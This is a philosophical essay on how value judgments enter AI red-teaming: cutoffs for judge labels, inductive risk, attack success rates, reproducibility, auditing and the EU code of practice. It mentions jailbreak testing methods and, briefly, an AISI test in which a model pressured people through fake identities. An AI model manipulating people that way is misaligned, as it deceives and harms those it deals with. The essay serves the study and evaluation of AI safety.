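The best criteria, such as "Gives a working method for making a nerve agent", make the first line factual and the second hard to reject. Chemists can say whether the method works, whatever they think of chemical weapons, and almost everyone agrees that sharing it is harmful. "Reveals a named person's diagnosis without her consent" is also factual enough, so Ana and Ben's verdict under rule 7 is neutral, even though they disagree about whether such leaks are always harmful.

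If a rule is vague but not evaluative, verdicts on clear cases are neutral. Verdicts on borderline cases are neutral only if the standard also sets a cutoff, such as defining "scaled" as more than 100 messages, though some people will then evade the rule by staying just under the limit. If a rule prohibits degrading or seriously harmful content, judges still have to make a value judgment, even if the label is changed from "harmful" to "violating".

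Even where the rewriting works, it has drawbacks. Nagel accepted that the rewritten statements would often be too unwieldy for people to use. A finding that 12 per cent of replies broke rule 7 of one company's standard can easily become "12 per cent unsafe" in a headline, and readers then supply the second line of the argument without noticing. The terms used in testing make this more likely. AILuminate's labels are "violating" and "non-violating", but MLCommons calls the prompts "hazardous" and the automated judges "safety evaluators".

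The largest drawback is that people can only write rules about what they have thought of. Red teams are useful partly because they find what Chouldechova and colleagues call "unknown unknowns", which a standard written before the test may not cover. If AISI's staff had written a standard that, like their instructions to Mythos 5, did not mention manipulating people, and had followed it strictly, they would have had to record the pressure from fake identities as "non-violating". They could have reported that something had gone badly wrong only by making a value judgment of their own.

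## Do values enter when a judge decides that the evidence is enough?

Suppose a company's rule 9 covers any code that would delete a user's files. The rule contains no value terms, and a programmer could usually run a script to find out whether it breaks the rule. But a judge with a thousand replies to label by Friday can't run them all. She reads one script, thinks there is about a 30 per cent chance that it would delete files, and has to mark it "violating" or "non-violating". An argument that the philosopher Richard Rudner published in 1953 implies that she can't choose either label without making a value judgment.

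### Rudner's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. The evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So before accepting one, a scientist has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgments as scientists.

Rudner used "how bad" to mean "the importance, in the typically ethical sense, of making a mistake" (quoted in Douglas). Carl Hempel later named the problem inductive risk, the risk of accepting something false or rejecting something true.

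Rudner wanted an argument that would apply even to a perfect scientist. Dressel's *Inductive risk* explains that Rudner was dissatisfied with the usual complaints, such as that scientists are only human or that values influence what they study. A perfect judge of scripts would never get tired or misread rule 9, but she would still have to decide whether 30 per cent was enough.

One of Rudner's examples was the first atomic bomb. Before the test in New Mexico in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Nobody put the chance above about one in three million, according to a biography of the physicist Edward Teller quoted in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk* (Hoyningen-Huene, 2023). That would have been an acceptable risk in any other enterprise, but here a mistake would have killed everyone on Earth, so the physicists wanted to be surer.

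Douglas distinguishes two roles for values. In the direct role, a value is itself a reason for a conclusion, as when a judge marks a script "violating" because she wants a rival's chatbot to look bad. In the indirect role, values only help her decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Douglas allows moral values only the indirect role when scientists interpret evidence. New evidence can help tell the two roles apart. If somebody runs the script and it crashes, a judge who was only being careful will change her label.

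### Working out the cutoff

Write $p$ for the probability that the script works, $C_{\text{miss}}$ for the cost of passing a script that works, and $C_{\text{false}}$ for the cost of flagging one that doesn't. "Cost" here means anything bad about the mistake, such as a user's lost photographs or a student's wasted afternoon when the chatbot refuses to help with harmless code. If the judge passes the script, the expected cost is $p \times C_{\text{miss}}$. If she flags it, the expected cost is $(1-p) \times C_{\text{false}}$. She does better to flag it when

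$$p \times C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p) \times C_{\text{false}}$$

which is the same as

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The right-hand side is her cutoff. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 0.5, and she passes the script because her estimate of 0.3 is below it. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, so she flags the same script on the same estimate.

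Dressel derives a more general formula that also includes the benefits of correct labels. It gives the same cutoff if each cost above is defined as how much worse the wrong label is than the right one.

A cutoff of 0.5 isn't neutral, because it is right only if losing photographs and wasting an afternoon are equally bad. The judge could instead choose a cutoff at random. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, points out that if a scientist settles such a choice by rolling a die, it isn't obvious which values she is relying on, and perhaps she is relying on none. But the judge's labels affect people, and Douglas argues that scientists, like everyone else, have a responsibility not to be reckless or negligent.

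Dressel concludes that Rudner's argument doesn't show that a perfect scientist must use moral values. She could set her cutoff by the scientific consequences alone, such as the effort other researchers would waste on a false result. He does think she should consider moral consequences when the scientific ones are evenly balanced, since she can then do some good without harming science. This approach is of little use to a red team. Mislabelling one script hardly affects the progress of science, so the scientific consequences will nearly always be balanced, and people usually commission the test because they are worried about the moral ones.

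### What a cutoff does to a published rate

In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, GPT-4o graded replies from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6 per cent when every score of at least 3 counted as a success, and 1.3 per cent when only the top score counted, as in some published studies. Agreement with the human labels was also lower under the stricter cutoff, with a kappa of 0.31 rather than 0.65. Another judging prompt used a scale from 0 to 10, and its success rate stayed between 5.6 and 6.2 per cent whatever the cutoff, because most of the scores were near one end of the scale or the other.

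These figures show how much a cutoff can matter, but they illustrate Rudner's argument imperfectly. The judge was prompted to rate how destructive or harmful the text was on a 1–5 scale, so a 3 could mean either that the judge was certain the reply was moderately harmful or that it suspected serious harm but wasn't sure. The score alone doesn't show which. In the first case, a higher cutoff changes the criterion, because it requires worse harm rather than stronger evidence.

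Which judge a team should use also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Against the human labels, GPT-4o with written rules had 9 misses and 8 false alarms, and Meta's classifier had 3 misses and 20 false alarms. If all mistakes are equally bad, GPT-4o is better, with 17 mistakes against 23. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the classifier is better, with a weighted total of 3 × 9 + 20 = 47 against GPT-4o's 9 × 9 + 8 = 89. The classifier becomes the better choice once a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm. A team that picked the judge with the higher kappa would choose GPT-4o, perhaps without considering how bad a miss is.

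### Decisions before the label

Douglas argues that scientists face inductive risk well before they accept or reject a hypothesis. Her main example is a study of rats dosed with dioxin, in which toxicologists disagreed about some of the liver slides. Experts evaluated the slides three times over 12 years, and repeating the study with a more decisive method would have cost millions of dollars. Calling every borderline slide malignant makes dioxin look more dangerous and could lead to needlessly strict regulation, while calling them all benign could leave the public exposed. Douglas thinks weighing these consequences can help toxicologists decide how sure they need to be about a slide.

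Red teams make similar decisions. In the study by Wan and colleagues, the human labeller could mark a reply "unsure" and come back to it, but every reply eventually had to count as a success or a failure. The HarmBench classifier processed only the first 1,500 characters of each reply, so it could not detect anything dangerous that came later. Whoever sets such a limit accepts some risk of missing dangerous replies, presumably to save time or computing power, even if nobody thinks of it as a decision about evidence.

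### Jeffrey: report a probability

In 1956 Richard Jeffrey rejected the first step of Rudner's argument because he thought scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. In a passage that Hoyningen-Huene quotes, he wrote that "the activity proper to the scientist is the assignment of probabilities". He agreed that accepting a hypothesis would take a value judgment, and saw this as a reason not to accept any. For example, evidence for the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus might be strong enough for giving the vaccine to mice but far too weak for giving it to children, so there is no single point at which a scientist should accept the hypothesis.

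A company that blocks flagged replies and a researcher who collects examples of dangerous code may likewise want different cutoffs for the script. The judge can serve both by reporting 0.3 and letting each of them decide the label.

A team can even report a rate this way. If $p_i$ is the probability that reply $i$ breaks the rule, the expected rate over $n$ replies is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

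If 100 scripts each have a 30 per cent chance of working, a cutoff of 0.5 gives a success rate of zero and a cutoff of 0.1 gives 100 per cent. The average probability, 30 per cent, is the best estimate of the share of scripts that work, and the judge can calculate it without knowing how bad a mistake would be.

The estimate depends on how accurate the probabilities are. About three in ten of the scripts that a judge rates at 0.3 should work, and the team would have to run a sample of them to check. Most scores from automated judges are not probabilities in this sense. If a judge scores nearly everything close to 0 or 10, a team that treats its scores as probabilities will probably be far too confident.

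Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that anyone who says a hypothesis has a probability of 0.3 is accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is 0.3, and someone has to decide that the evidence for this second hypothesis is sufficient. Jeffrey denied that assigning a probability means accepting a hypothesis about that probability. Douglas has objected that Jeffrey would then need a probability for the probability, and another for that one, without end.

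The regress doesn't seem to be a serious problem. In the dioxin study, the statistics depend on assumptions about how cancer rates vary between groups of rats, and on toxicologists having read the slides correctly. Researchers can check some of these things, make rough allowances for others, and stop there. Similarly, a judge can be 30 per cent confident that a script works without a theory of her own reliability, just as someone can bet on a horse without one.

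But when the judge sends in a probability of 0.3, she also decides that her estimate is good enough for people to use, and how good it needs to be depends on what they will do with it. She could have asked a programmer, who might have said 0.6. A follower of Jeffrey can say that she is only deciding how much work to do, which even the traditional ideal leaves to values. That seems right if she also says that she spent two minutes reading the script and didn't run it, because without that information 0.3 looks more exact than it is.

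In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She argues that, for practical reasons, they have to make value judgments when they communicate their results. Labelling forms create a small version of this problem. If the form offers only "unlikely", "possible" and "likely", a judge whose opinion falls between two of them must choose one, and she can reasonably lean away from the mistake she thinks is worse.

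### Levi: believing is not acting

Isaac Levi agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but he distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding how to act. Someone who is fairly sure that a mushroom is edible may still refuse to eat it for fear of poisoning, but that fear gives her no reason to change her mind about whether it is edible. Levi thought that a scientist who wants only the truth should treat all errors as equally serious and suspend judgment when the evidence is too weak. She still has to choose how cautious to be, but for Levi that choice concerns only her search for the truth, not the practical harm an error might do.

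A red team could follow Levi by adding a third label. It might mark scripts "violating" above 0.95, "non-violating" below 0.05, and "undecided" in between. The script at 0.3 would be "undecided" no matter how much anyone's photographs were worth, and the company would have to decide what to do about it.

Physicists worked more or less like this when they discovered the Higgs boson. Before announcing the discovery in 2012, they required a signal so strong that known physics would produce one like it less than once in three million tries, partly because a false discovery would have misdirected later research. Douglas explains such strict standards differently, by pointing out that hardly anyone suffers while physicists wait for more data. Red teams are in a different position, because people may suffer while a team waits.

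A third label can also make the success rate misleading. If only "violating" replies count as successes, every undecided reply counts as a failed attack, so a more cautious judge makes the chatbot look safer. The team can prevent this by publishing the number of undecided replies next to the rate.

Hoyningen-Huene believes that cases like the bomb test refute both Jeffrey and Levi, because even in pure research scientists must judge whether an experiment is safe to run, and they use moral values to do it. Scientists do make such judgments, but exploding a bomb is an action, and the traditional ideal has always let moral values govern how people carry out experiments. AISI likewise had to be sure enough that nothing would go wrong before it left internet access on in July 2026. That decision about how to run the test is separate from what the staff should conclude about the models' behaviour.

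Hoyningen-Huene also argues that inductive risk doesn't threaten objectivity, because moral values can only make scientists demand more evidence than usual. This can't be right when a judge has only two labels. If she must be 90 per cent sure before she marks a script "non-violating", rather than 50, she will mark scripts "violating" when the probability that they violate is just over 10 per cent. Values can make both standards stricter only if she is also allowed to say that she doesn't know.

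### Betz: hedge until nobody can reasonably doubt it

Betz thinks the argument from inductive risk rests on a false assumption that scientists have to choose between plain statements like "dioxin causes cancer" and "dioxin doesn't cause cancer". He thinks they can instead give a range, say that something is possible, or state what follows if one accepts a certain error rate. If a claim is still open to doubt, they can weaken it until it is as certain as facts everybody relies on, such as that coal burns. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. The panel instructs its authors to say so when they understand a process poorly, and to give an order of magnitude, a range or a full set of probabilities only when they know enough.

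A red team can often do this. Suppose it tests 1,000 scripts, of which 40 delete files, 930 do nothing, and 30 can't be made to run properly. The team can report that between 4 and 7 per cent of the scripts break rule 9, without deciding whether the 30 doubtful ones do. Researchers can treat doubtful liver slides the same way, by counting them all as malignant, then all as benign, and publishing both results.

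Hedging helps less when the doubt is about the judge's accuracy. "GPT-4o's scores give 4.6 per cent at a cutoff of 3 and 1.3 per cent at a cutoff of 5" is as certain as arithmetic, but it describes only GPT-4o's scores, and readers want to know how many replies were harmful. To establish that beyond reasonable doubt, the team would have to allow for GPT-4o's mistakes, and the resulting range might be too wide to show which of two chatbots is safer. A weaker claim such as "This script might delete files" is hard to deny, but it can be useless because it is also true of many scripts that turn out to be harmless.

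Betz also discusses Douglas's objection, from 2009, that deciding to ignore some remaining uncertainty "is always a moral judgment". He replies that some doubts have no practical bearing, such as the doubt that Africa is larger than Australia. His example is convincing, but the bomb test suggests that what counts as a reasonable doubt depends on what is at stake. The physicists worried about a chance of one in three million, which would normally be too small to mention. Betz's standard is probably strict enough for most of what chatbots write. A red team that tests whether a chatbot can help somebody start an epidemic may need a stricter one, and it would have to consider how bad an epidemic would be to decide that.

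### Who chooses the cutoff if the team publishes its scores?

If a team publishes a probability for every reply, it can leave the decision about how bad a miss is to readers who want to act on the results. For the script at 0.3, it could write "flag this if you think a miss is more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm", since 0.7 divided by 0.3 is about 2.3. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has proposed that seismologists give earthquake warnings in this form.

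Betz thinks this is how it should be, because in a democracy the public's representatives, rather than scientists, should decide how much risk to take. The argument is weaker when the reader is the company that made the chatbot. A false alarm may delay its launch, while much of the harm from a miss falls on other people, so the company has a reason to choose a high cutoff. A regulator could choose a lower cutoff, but only if the team has published a score for each reply, because nobody can work out individual scores from an average.

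Before the test, a team could also consult the people affected and write the cutoff into its standard, so that "violating" means "at least 10 per cent likely to break rule 9". The judge would then apply somebody else's view of how bad each kind of error would be, much as she applies somebody else's rule. Dressel favours this kind of consultation because it gives people more say than a chance to reject the choice afterwards. He admits that it is slow and expensive, and that it suits general guidelines better than the many technical choices in a single study.

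Readers also can't change those technical choices using the published scores. Dressel doubts that readers can easily work out what a study would have found if the scientists had made different choices. Anyone can apply a new cutoff to the scores in a few seconds, but if the judge read only the first 1,500 characters of each reply, no cutoff will show how it would have scored the full replies.

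## What can a second team reproduce?

Publishing every score lets readers choose their own cutoff, but they still can't tell whether another team would have got the same scores. Suppose Ana's team publishes its test of a chatbot, and Ben, who now works elsewhere, tries to repeat it with his own team. He could try to get the same replies from the chatbot. He could give the replies Ana collected to his own judges and see whether they reach the same labels under her criterion, or he could have them use his own. He could also check only her conclusion that this chatbot is safer than a rival. People call each of these reproducing a result, but Ben could succeed at one and fail at another, and he needs to share Ana's values for only some of them.

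### The same replies

Getting the same replies doesn't depend on anyone's values, but it is hard. Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random. Testers can reduce the randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, but replies still vary, for instance because of how the provider's computers batch requests together, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). (The guidance doesn't cover red teaming, but red teams test the same models.) Two providers may also run the same model with noticeably different results. Once a provider has changed or retired a model, repeating its behaviour may be impossible (*AgentStripes*, 2026), and Ben can then only read Ana's logs.

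If the chatbot is still available, Ben doesn't need to match Ana's replies one by one. A chatbot that leaks medical records in 10 per cent of attempts will usually leak them between 4 and 16 times in a hundred. If Ana counts 7 leaks and Ben counts 13, chance alone could explain the difference. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of two models in ten languages, in which government institutes ran the English requests three times and the Japanese ones twice. The institutes judged the results consistent enough to rely on a single run for each language, though they recommend several runs in future.

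### The same labels under Ana's criterion

If Ben works from Ana's logs, only the labels can differ. Much of the joint test worked like this. Singapore's institute collected the replies and wrote a single annotation guide, and institutes in other countries labelled the replies in languages their staff knew. One reply in Cantonese explained how to make AI-generated videos of a public figure for spreading fake news, and added a warning against doing so. This was acceptable under the guide's definition, which the Canadian institute's annotator found questionable but followed anyway. Ben could do the same with a criterion he dislikes, so he doesn't have to share Ana's values to reproduce her labels.

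The guide didn't settle every case so easily. Another user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The reply gave practical details and some warnings. The automated judge accepted it, partly because of the warnings, but the human annotator rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to endorse the idea despite them. Both applied criteria under which a reply must not "endorse, enable or encourage" the misconduct, but people can reasonably disagree about what counts as endorsement.

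Labels can also differ because the criterion depends on something it doesn't mention. The joint test covered copyright violations, and copyright law varies by country. The Canadian institute noted that T. S. Eliot's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so a request meant to test for misuse of *The Waste Land* was no longer a valid test there. An annotator in a country that still protected the poem could have labelled the same reply differently, and both labels would have been correct.

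Automated judges don't always reproduce even their own labels. In a study of medical AI, *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded a full set of answers twice, on different days. Some comparisons between pairs of answers changed, but the overall conclusions held.

Changing the judge matters far more. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave eight language models the same 900 replies and the same written criterion, which sorted replies into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The models labelled between 1.0 and 24.8 per cent of the replies as compliance. Without the three small models that produced the lowest figures, the range was 12.2 to 24.8 per cent. Those three tended to label a harmful reply as an evasion if it was written as fiction or history, although the criterion reserved that label for replies without harmful detail. They were misapplying the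 criterion, so a difference in values can't explain this.

Pairs of human annotators did better, with kappas of 0.80 on 40 replies from one chatbot and 0.70 on 38 from another, using a slightly more detailed version of the criterion. The experiment by Wan and colleagues couldn't measure agreement between people because it had only one human labeller. The samples are small, but they suggest that two careful people can mostly reproduce each other's labels when the criterion is close to "gives what was asked".

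A criterion such as "degrading" would make Ben's task harder. If he decided for himself which replies are degrading, his verdicts would match Ana's only if they had similar views about what degrades people. He could instead predict what her team would say, but his result would then be a finding about her team.

### The same labels under Ben's criterion

If Ben uses his own criterion, his labels will match Ana's only if their values are close enough, or if the replies happen to include no case that the two criteria would label differently. Both teams will flag advice to drink bleach. They will agree about the leaked medical history only if Ben's criterion also covers lost privacy. If it doesn't, neither team has made a mistake, and it would be misleading to say that Ben failed to replicate Ana's result.

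A second team can keep the first team's criterion and still change the procedure. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that repeating the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement. To measure toxic speech in Canada, for example, a team needs one definition but different procedures for English and French. On the other hand, a team could repeat a test exactly on a new version of a chatbot without knowing that its developers had trained it on the test questions. The two scores would then not be comparable.

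### What a success rate estimates

A team that reports a success rate is using it to estimate something it can't observe directly. Chouldechova and colleagues set this out with the ideal criterion $s$, which returns 1 if a response $R$ to a request $P$ really is a success and 0 if it isn't. Suppose someone picks $P$ at random from all the requests the team cares about. The quantity the team is after is the probability of a real success:

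$$a = \Pr[\,s(R; P) = 1\,]$$

In practice, the team has a limited list of requests instead of the full range, and a judge $J$ instead of $s$.

Chouldechova and colleagues say that comparing published success rates is meaningful when two conditions hold. The first is conceptual coherence, which requires the underlying quantities to be comparable. The second is measurement validity, which requires each published rate to measure its quantity well.

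Their example of incoherence comes from medicine. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would not show which drug was better, however many patients it enrolled. Red teams can make the same mistake through how they count. Suppose a request has a 1 per cent chance of success on each independent try. If Ana sends it once, her chance of recording a success is 1 per cent. If Ben sends it 392 times and records a success when at least one try works, his chance is

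$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{392} = 1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$$

Over many requests like this one, Ana would report a rate of about 1 per cent and Ben about 98 per cent for the same chatbot. The number 392 comes from a published study comparing two attacks, in which one attack got 392 tries at each request and only a single reply was counted for the other.

Both figures are correct, and anyone can do the arithmetic, whatever their values. Which figure a reader should care about depends partly on how persistent real attackers are, which is a factual question, and partly on how bad a single success would be. For example, one working recipe for a nerve agent in 392 tries would matter even to a reader who could ignore one insulting poem.

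Values in the ideal criterion can also affect whether two rates are comparable. If $s$ is "reveals a named person's diagnosis without her consent", then $a$ is a plain fact about the chatbot and the chosen range of requests. If $s$ is "harmful", Ana and Ben may be estimating different quantities under the same name, in which case their rates would not be comparable even if both teams had perfect judges.

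### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping the criteria and the judges the same in any comparison. This is sensible but not enough, because a judge may make different mistakes about different chatbots.

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it labels as successes. If $a$ is the true success rate, then on average the judge will report

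$$\text{expected rate} = \text{TPR} \times a + \text{FPR} \times (1 - a)$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, so $a$ is 0.5 for both, and the judge labels 80 per cent of each system's replies correctly. The table shows one way this could happen with 1,000 replies from each system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 500 | 500 |
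| True-positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False-positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Real successes that the judge flags | 380 | 450 |
| Real failures that the judge flags | 80 | 150 |
| Correct labels | 800 | 800 |
| Reported success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The formula gives 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 for system A and 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 for system B. The two systems are equally vulnerable, but system B looks considerably less safe. If Ben repeats the test with the same judge, he will get roughly 0.46 and 0.60 again, reproducing Ana's error along with her result. Getting the same rates with a different judge wouldn't prove much either, because two judges can report the same overall rate and disagree about individual replies, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes.

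OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. After reviewing many of the replies by hand, OpenAI (2025) concluded that most of the apparent gap came from errors by its automated judge. The judge misgraded replies from every model, but more often those from the Claude models. It typically erred when a model steered the user towards something acceptable instead of bluntly refusing.

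One example shows why it can be hard to say what counts as a judge's error. A landlord writes that he despises babies, weak old people and people with disabilities, and asks what he can say to prospective tenants to stay professional and within anti-discrimination law. Opus 4 told him to use lawful criteria, such as credit and rental history, and to apply them equally to everyone. The automated judge marked this reply as a failure, and OpenAI counted that label as a mistake. Most people would probably agree with OpenAI, but someone who thinks the landlord wanted a respectable pretext, and that Opus 4 gave him one, could say the judge was right.

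If Ben knows the judge's error rates, he can correct for them by rearranging the formula:

$$a = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For system A this is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60, and for system B it is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, so both come to 0.5. But to find the error rates, somebody has to apply the ideal criterion correctly to a sample of replies. If people need values to apply that criterion, they need them for the correction too. Ana and Ben could then calculate different error rates for the same judge on the same replies.

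### Is one chatbot safer?

Even a perfectly measured success rate doesn't by itself show that one system is safer than another. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the general point as a formula:

$$M \wedge A \to I$$

A measurement supports an inference only when combined with certain assumptions. This point comes from a discussion of testing how well programs predict things, but it also applies to red teaming. Some of the assumptions behind "this chatbot is safer" are factual, such as that the test requests resemble what real users will send. Others concern how much each kind of harm matters.

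Suppose both teams find that in a hundred attempts to elicit each kind of failure, chatbot A leaks medical records 8 times and gives dangerous dieting advice once, while chatbot B leaks records twice and gives the advice 5 times. If every failure counts equally, B is safer, with 7 failures against A's 9. But if the dieting advice is more than one and a half times as bad as a leak, A is safer. Ana and Ben could therefore reproduce each other's counts and still reach opposite conclusions. To reach the same conclusion, they need to agree only roughly on how bad the advice is compared with a leak, since anyone who thinks it is twice as bad, or ten times as bad, will judge A safer.

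A second team can also reproduce a conclusion without reproducing the labels behind it. Wan and colleagues compared eight judges, whose estimates of the difference between two attacks ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points, but all eight ranked the same attack as more effective. Rankings are less secure when the difference is smaller. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the order reversed, with rates of 64 and 36 per cent.

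### Two careful teams with different labels

Suppose that Ana's and Ben's teams share their logs, check each other's work for mistakes, and agree on all the facts about the leak, including that the woman will never find out. Ana's team still labels the leak harmful, and Ben's still labels it safe. People with different views about value judgments would explain the disagreement differently.

| View | Why the labels differ | Can both be right? | What might help |
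|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | At least one team has made an error, perhaps about what is bad for people | No | Better evidence or arguments about harm |
| Expressivism | The teams have different attitudes to the same facts | Nobody can consistently accept both | Reflection and persuasion, which may not succeed |
| Relativism | The teams are judging by different standards | Yes, each by its own standard | Naming the standard next to the label |
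| A fixed written standard | The teams have answered different questions | Yes, if they applied different rules | Giving both teams the same rule |

A realist can't find out which team is wrong just by asking a third team to repeat the test. The third team's agreement with Ana would be evidence of harm only if its members are good judges of harm, and Ben may doubt that they are. For an expressivist, the mismatch doesn't suggest a flaw in either test.

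The relativist's explanation of why two teams disagree works best if the teams come from communities with different norms. If they come from the same community and share one standard, at least one team has misjudged what that standard requires, and the relativist has to attribute the disagreement to error, much as the realist does.

Someone who relies on written standards would first ask which rule each team applied. If Ana's team applied a ban on revealing medical records without consent, and Ben's applied a ban on replies that cause distress, their labels don't conflict. If both teams applied the same rule without error, that person would have to admit that the rule left something for the judges to decide.

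The teams can test this by swapping criteria. Ana's team relabels the replies under Ben's written criterion, and Ben's team relabels them under Ana's. If the labels change with the criterion, the original disagreement came from the criteria. If each team gives the same labels under either criterion, its members are relying on something the written criteria don't state.

The swap would show the teams whether to argue about the choice of criterion or about how to read it, but not which view of value judgments is correct. If the labels follow the criteria, a realist can say that one criterion is wrong about harm, an expressivist can say that the teams favour different criteria, and a relativist can say that each criterion suits its own community.

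### What high agreement shows

Agreement can rise without anyone learning anything new about the replies. In Bin Safi's study, some chatbots answered the opposite of a harmful question. A user who asked how to steal card data, for example, might be told how to protect it. The judges disagreed about whether this was a refusal or an evasion. Bin Safi ruled it an evasion and revised one judge's labels to fit, which raised agreement among three judges on the contested replies from 49 to 74 per cent. The labels now reflected more nearly the same criterion, applied to the same replies.

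A ruling on what counts as "degrading" could raise agreement in the same way, and the criterion would still be evaluative. High agreement is therefore a sign of a shared criterion, which may or may not be value-neutral.

Agreement may not even show that the judges share a criterion. On another set of 900 replies, one small model in the same study gave the same label as a reference judge 78 per cent of the time, yet the reference judge labelled 128 replies as compliance and the small model labelled none. Agreement was still that high because most of the replies were refusals, and the labels for those mostly matched. Teams that compare labels should therefore publish the counts for each label as well as the overall agreement.

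Better evidence of neutrality would come from judges who disagree about the relevant values but still give the same labels. The Cantonese annotator who followed a definition despite finding it questionable is a small example. Ben could recruit half his judges from people who think medical privacy is sacred and half from people who think it's overrated. If both halves agree that the leak broke the rule about medical records, the label probably doesn't depend on how much the judges value privacy. It could still depend on another value that both halves share, and Ben can check for that only if he thinks of the value and finds people who reject it.

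## What can an auditor certify?

Few readers of a red-team report will repeat the test, so most have to rely on an independent auditor who examines the team's records and vouches for them. If an auditor vouches for the finding that the leaked medical history broke rule 7, she may mean only that the team applied the rule correctly, but readers may take her to mean that rule 7 is a good rule, which is much harder to certify.

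### Checking a label and choosing a rule

An auditor who finds rule 7 absurdly strict can still certify that a reply broke it, just as a driving examiner who thinks the speed limit is too low can fail a learner for breaking it. She can also certify that every judge worked from the same wording and that nobody changed the labels after seeing the total. She needs the logs and an understanding of how such tests work, but she doesn't need to share the values of whoever wrote the rule. Her certificate may even be more convincing if she dislikes the rule, since she had no wish to see it enforced.

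An auditor can confirm that labels are correct without making value judgments only if the labelling rule can be applied without them. Rewriting "harmful" as "meets criterion C" has the same limit. If a rule bans degrading replies, the auditor can still confirm that two people labelled every reply and agreed on 90 per cent of them. But to confirm that the labels are correct, she would usually have to judge for herself what is degrading.

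Choosing a speed limit requires a value judgment as well as technical knowledge. A physicist can calculate how far a car travels before it stops, and a surgeon knows what injuries a pedestrian suffers when hit at 30 miles an hour. But neither can determine from that knowledge how many broken legs are acceptable in exchange for quicker journeys. Drivers and pedestrians have a claim to a say in that decision, and democracies usually leave it to elected officials. The same goes for deciding what a chatbot may tell people about dieting. A nurse from an eating-disorder ward has knowledge that the rule's author badly needs, but the rule will also affect a patient's overweight father, who wants a strict diet plan.

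To certify that a criterion is right, a person needs expertise and either the authority to choose the criterion for everyone, as a legislature has, or reasons that the people affected can examine and accept. Authority settles only which rule applies, not whether the rule is good, since a legislature can pass a foolish speed limit. An auditor can certify that a body with the right to decide adopted the criterion and published its reasons. If she adds that the criterion is right, she is making a value judgment, which carries only as much weight as her reasons for it.

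### An error that anyone can find

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, supply a good exercise for an auditor, apparently by accident. They point out that a refusal rate treats every category of harmful request as equally common, although real users ask for some things far more often than others. They therefore recommend weighting the result by prevalence, the share of real queries that fall into each category:

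$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

Their illustration uses Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The table converts their figures to queries per 100,000 and adds a column that applies the formula again.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Calibrated frequency, as published | Calibrated frequency, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
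| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 140 | 7 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 790 | 1,150 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 5,930 | 120 | 901 |

The last two published results don't follow from the formula. Swapping the two prevalences reproduces them, so somebody probably put the prevalences in the wrong rows. This affects the conclusion, because violence looks like the larger problem in the published results, but sexual content does in the recalculated ones.

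Anyone can find this discrepancy by arithmetic, whatever they think of violent or sexual writing. To correct it, an auditor would check the data on real conversations to see which prevalence belongs to which category. She can't determine from those data whether one violent reply is worse than six sexual ones, or whether to count every reply that isn't a refusal as a failure, as the formula in effect does.

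### What current rules ask for

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, and in July 2025 the European Commission released a code of practice to help them comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary but thinks it may shape what people expect of developers worldwide. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may use other ways to show that they comply. The Commission's powers to request information, get access to models and recall them were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

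The code applies its safety rules to models that pose "systemic risks", roughly those capable enough to do large-scale damage. Under the commitments in *AI Act Documents*, a company that signs must write a framework for keeping these risks "acceptable", specify its own criteria for accepting a risk, and use them to decide whether to go ahead with the model. The code therefore leaves the choice of criteria to the company. The company can specify its criteria without publishing them, though the Commission can request information, which gives at least one outsider a way to see them.

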